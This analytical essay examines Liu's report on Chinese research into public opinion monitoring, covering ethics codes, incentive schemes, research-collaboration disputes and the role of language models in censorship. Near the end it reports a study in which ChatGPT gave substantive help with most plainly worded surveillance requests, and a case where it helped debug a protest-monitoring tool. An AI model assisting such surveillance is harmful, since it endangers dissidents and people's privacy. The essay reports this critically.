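Liu used case studies and an analysis of "all papers published in Chinese on 'public opinion'". He concluded that as many as a quarter of the papers help the Chinese government monitor and manipulate public opinion more strictly, and that career advancement was the likely motive. His abstract does not give the number of papers, the database they came from or the rules he used to sort them.

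The meaning of the result could depend on which Chinese term was searched, since "public opinion" can translate several. *Yuqing* is the usual word in the monitoring business, while *minyi* is closer to the will of the people, as in opinion polls. A search for *yuqing* would find many more papers about monitoring than a search for *minyi*, so a quarter could be a surprisingly low share for the first term or a very high one for the second.

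It is also hard to decide which papers "help" the government. Liu cites a 2013 study in which King, Pan and Roberts found that Chinese censors allowed a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts that might lead to collective action. A paper on detecting complaints about hospitals could help officials improve the hospitals or find protest organisers.

Even a perfect count of the papers would not show why scientists wrote them. Evidence that scientists who write about monitoring win more promotions than similar colleagues would help, but it would only show that the work helps their careers. If they dropped the subject when the state stopped rewarding it, that would be better evidence that they wrote for the rewards.

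Research on a related field gives Liu mixed support. Ma (2022), in *How does an authoritarian state co-opt its social scientists studying civil society?*, found that state funding was not an effective direct way to co-opt individual Chinese scholars, possibly because the money goes through institutions. This counts against a simple explanation in which scholars cooperate for funding, though promotion may matter where grants do not. But Ma also found that scholars who connected different intellectual communities tended to have new ideas that departed from the official line, which is roughly the effect Liu hoped international contact would have.

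### What the ethics codes cover

Liu also reviewed the codes of major academic organisations, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) and IEEE, an international association of engineers. He found no mention of surveillance or the manipulation of public opinion, except in the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. He contrasted this with the many rules and agreements on biomedicine and on other areas of AI.

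In June 2025, the IEEE code still did not mention surveillance, a gap he had found earlier. IEEE members promise to "protect the privacy of others" and avoid unlawful conduct. A critic could call political monitoring a breach of privacy, and an engineer in China could answer that it is legal there.

AAAS's omission of research on public opinion may be less revealing. Liu may have looked at the code that AAAS (2018) adopted for its meetings, which covers participants' behavior, including harassment, discrimination and conflicts of interest.

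NeurIPS introduced its code of ethics in the year Liu posted his report. In its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* (2023), NeurIPS told reviewers to consider whether a paper could "develop or extend harmful forms of surveillance", for example by analysing bulk data to predict people's immigration status. In the current code, included in its handbook (2026), NeurIPS warns against using surveillance to predict characteristics such as race or sexuality, or to endanger anyone's well-being, and strongly discourages work that could deny people privacy or free speech. The handbook lists penalties missing from the code on the NeurIPS website, such as revoking a paper's publication status and informing the offender's institution.

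But a program that sorts social media posts by their attitude to the government would not clearly break these rules. Political opinion is not among the code's examples of protected characteristics. Researchers must consult local law before they analyse bulk surveillance data, but this makes little difference where the law permits the surveillance. Informing an offender's institution would also do little to deter them if the institution asked for the work.

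Liu wanted more organisations to add such rules to their codes and publication reviews. This would do little about the papers he counted, which are in Chinese and would not normally be seen by foreign reviewers. A researcher could follow every NeurIPS rule in English-language papers and keep publishing on opinion monitoring in Chinese journals.

### Whether foreign rewards would work

Liu also recommended that academic organisations offer elite scientists from authoritarian countries "competitive incentive policies" to do research that promotes free expression. He also wanted academic institutions to work with international organisations, human rights groups and the media to raise awareness of digital surveillance and public opinion research.

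There is good evidence that scientists change subjects when their prospects change. In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared 6,926 US-based scientists who had co-written at least three papers with scientists in China to 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign co-authors were all elsewhere. After US–China tensions rose, the scientists with co-authors in China received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than the others and moved further from their usual topics. Those who changed topics generally lost less funding.

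However, these scientists changed topics to escape a penalty in the United States, whereas Liu wanted to attract scientists in China with a reward. Those who changed topics also tended to receive fewer citations, and the change did not protect the funding of early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent or those in the most politically sensitive fields. A Chinese scientist who gave up monitoring work might lose both state support and standing in the field, and a foreign reward would have to make up for these losses.

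The Chinese authorities can also reduce the value of foreign rewards. On 23 March 2026 NeurIPS published a rule that tied submissions to US sanctions, and two days later the China Computer Federation told Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers, according to Caixin Global (2026). The sanctions database included Megvii and CloudWalk, which are known for facial recognition. On 27 March the China Association for Science and Technology stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS. It also announced that papers at that year's conference would not count as representative achievements for its projects, according to AcademicJobs' *CAST's Bold Move*.

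NeurIPS reversed the rule and apologised that same day, Baptista reported for Reuters. Weeks later, The Wire China (2026) reported that the fallout had persisted. A NeurIPS paper is one of the best rewards the international community can offer a Chinese AI researcher, and Chinese organisations started devaluing it after only four days. They were responding to an attempt at exclusion, but they could also devalue a prize for research on free expression.

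Accepting such a prize could also be dangerous. Some winners of AAAS's award for scientific freedom and responsibility have risked their freedom or physical safety. The award comes with $5,000, which is little compared with the value of a career.

Liu's recommendation to involve human rights groups could make this worse. Since 2017, Chinese law has barred people in mainland China from taking money from foreign non-governmental organisations that have neither registered an office there nor filed their activities with the authorities. Foreign human rights groups are unlikely to be able to do either. Universities have more freedom to carry out ordinary academic exchanges, but they could lose it if officials saw their grants as part of a human rights campaign.

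A safer approach would be to reward work that is useful but not openly political, such as methods for analysing data without identifying anyone. More scientists could accept that kind of reward, but it would do less for free expression.

### Decoupling and the gene-edited babies

Liu already favored cooperation in his interview with ExecutiveBiz. He worried that decoupling, the deliberate reduction of technological and scientific ties between the United States and China, might make ethical problems harder to regulate. His example was the birth of a genetically modified baby in China in 2018. He said it was a big scandal, but that many people in China were excited about scientific progress and that the culture and norms there were very different. He thought something similar could happen with AI, and that a country might build an "AI human being" that would be very hard to control.

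The example does not support Liu very well. The scientist, He Jiankui, had trained at Rice University and Stanford, and several American scientists knew of his plans before he announced the birth of gene-edited twin girls. He had the kind of international academic ties Liu wanted, but they did not stop him. Chinese norms were also not very different from those abroad. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and China later made implanting gene-edited embryos a crime.

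International contact may still have helped, since the worldwide outcry embarrassed the Chinese government and gave it a reason to act. But the government had little to gain from gene-edited babies, whereas it wants public opinion monitoring and pays for it. Foreign criticism is therefore much less likely to persuade it.

### The dispute over research ties

In the 2023 report, Liu proposed an approach he called "Regulatory Collaboration", in which academic organisations would set standards for research and keep working with scientists from authoritarian countries. He opposed an "Exclusionary Stance", which would shut those scientists out of international exchange. He thought exclusion would give xenophobic politicians too much influence over universities, and cited the China Initiative, a US Justice Department programme against economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. He said the programme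 had reduced research productivity.

Liu cites an early version of a study that supports his claim about productivity, although it measured the effects of a related set of investigations by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The published version is *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024), by Ruixue Jia (not the Jia who wrote *Authoritarian Privacy*), Roberts and colleagues. It compared 35,140 life scientists in the United States who had worked with colleagues in China with 78,086 whose foreign collaborators were in other countries. After the investigations began in 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published 2.1 per cent fewer papers in the main biomedical database than otherwise expected, and citations to their papers there fell by about 10 per cent.

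The fall began before the pandemic and was larger in fields that relied more on NIH money and on collaboration with China. Several of the 12 scientists interviewed said they had become less willing to start projects with colleagues in China. This is fairly strong evidence that political pressure damages research, but the study covers only the life sciences. It also does not show whether the damage was justified, which depends on how much harm the lost collaborations would have done.

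Computer scientists seem to have felt the pressure too. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022), a survey of scientists of Chinese origin in the United States, found that engineering and computer science faculty were especially likely to consider avoiding federal grants. In *The China Initiative must end* (2022), Thorp complained that there was very little evidence of anyone passing trade secrets to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, which AAAS publishes, so Liu had at least one ally at an organisation whose code he criticised.

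The case for stricter limits comes from *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a December 2025 report by the consultancy Strategy Risks. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) summarises the report's findings. Two state-backed laboratories, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute and Zhejiang Lab, have co-written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020. The Shanghai institute's director came from the company that built the policing platform behind mass detentions in Xinjiang. The institute has partnered with MIT, Stanford and Liu's university, Berkeley.

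Some of the joint work is close to surveillance. Zhejiang Lab was a formal partner in a British programme that had $13 million of public money and worked on recognising people by the way they walk. Chinese authorities use this technology to identify people whose faces they cannot see. Strategy Risks also looked at about 30 AI ethics centres and found that only two had publicly condemned Chinese abuses of AI between 2020 and 2025. This finding fits Liu's complaint that academics have neglected the subject.

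The report is less convincing when it treats any technique that could help surveillance as surveillance. One of its examples is AlphaTracker, a program that researchers developed to track laboratory animals. Neither the report's count of joint papers nor Liu's count of Chinese papers measures how much the research helped the police. The two laboratories published about 11,000 papers, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025), so nearly three-quarters had no overseas co-author. Ending the collaborations would therefore slow the laboratories but not stop them.

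Still, the report shows a weakness in Liu's argument. He assumed that foreign rewards would draw scientists away from serving the state, but a scientist can accept those rewards and still serve it. Someone might write a paper with an American professor on how to track people, gain a better reputation from it, and then use the same method in a police project. In that case, the collaboration would help the state without changing anyone's loyalties.

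Strategy Risks recommends human rights checks on research partners and full disclosure of international partnerships, and Liu could accept both. A university can refuse to work on gait recognition with a laboratory that serves the police and still welcome Chinese scientists at its conferences. That seems better than unconditional collaboration or bans by nationality. Someone would still have to decide which projects are too risky, and AlphaTracker shows how easy it would be to make a mistake.

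### Language models and the need for scientists

Liu's plan also depends on how much governments still need academic scientists. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now sort posts by topic and attitude without a program designed for each task. In *The party's AI*, a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) studied procurement documents, company filings and job advertisements in China. They found that AI now does much of the work of online censorship, while people handle satire, coded language and changes in the party line. Most of these people are not scientists. In a sample of 100 advertisements for content reviewers, the most common pay was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), and most jobs required little more than a bachelor's degree and basic computer skills.

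The Human Rights Foundation also paid for this research, but there is other evidence that much of the work happens outside universities. ChinaFile's *Message Control* describes a company that was already tracking online reactions to the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang when he died in February 2020. Wang, Huang and Yin found in *How Public Opinion Monitoring Services Are Reshaping Chinese Media* that Chinese media organisations sell monitoring services too. Tencent and Baidu sell censorship tools to smaller firms. Liu's academic incentives would have little effect on the people who do this work, except for company researchers who want to publish at conferences such as NeurIPS.

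General-purpose chatbots make specialists even less necessary. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, found that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plainly worded surveillance requests. In February 2025, OpenAI banned accounts linked to China that had used ChatGPT to fix code for a tool meant to monitor social media for human rights demonstrations and pass the information to Chinese authorities. OpenAI could cut off those users, which no academic ethics committee could have done, but the users could switch to a model that runs on their own computers.

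Scientists remain important where the market is too small to interest companies. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models, including DeepSeek's, work poorly in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. In 2023 China's education ministry set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models for these languages. One of its aims is to build a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics and feelings online and give early warnings.

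Liu's premise holds here, because the government needs academic experts and cannot easily replace them. If several refused to work on the platform, it might take much longer to build. But these experts work in a state laboratory, where the government provides the funding and sets the priorities, on what officials regard as a matter of national unity. They would have more to lose than almost any other scientists in China if they accepted a foreign reward to work on free expression instead.
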